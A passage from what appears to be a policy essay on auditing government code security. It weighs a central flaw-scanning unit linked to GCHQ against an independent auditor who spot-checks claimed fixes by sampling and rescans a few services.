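A central unit connected to an intelligence agency may have another conflict of interest. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A scan of government code may uncover a flaw in a component that other countries also use, and the agency might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than report it. CSIS recommends that US agencies not withhold any flaws they discover while reviewing new models, because rivals with similar models could soon find the same ones. The same argument applies to flaws found in government code.

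Defenders of a central unit can reply that nobody else has the skill to do this work. Few people can assess an AI-generated report of a five-step attack, and fewer still have security clearance and access to the most capable models. If the government moved half of them to a separate inspectorate, it would have fewer people to find and fix flaws. An unskilled auditor might also delay repairs to the letters page by demanding paperwork from the two developers responsible for them.

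The reply is convincing about finding flaws but less so about checking repairs. Suppose departments report that they have fixed 60 critical flaws. An auditor picks 30 at random and has a security tester repeat each recorded attack on a safe copy of the service. If four of the 60 are still open, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. At half a day per test, the check takes one person three weeks. The tester needs some skill, but far less than the person who discovered the flaws. The auditor should also look at some findings that departments downgraded.

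This check can't reveal flaws that the original scan missed. To find those, a separate team has to rescan some of the same services, which does take scarce expertise. The ControlPlane researcher showed that an outsider with commercially available models can do useful work on published code. For closed code, the auditor could hire a cleared security firm or borrow specialists from AISI, provided they had not worked on the original scan. Rescanning even a few services a year would help, as long as the auditor chose them and the central unit didn't know the selection in advance.
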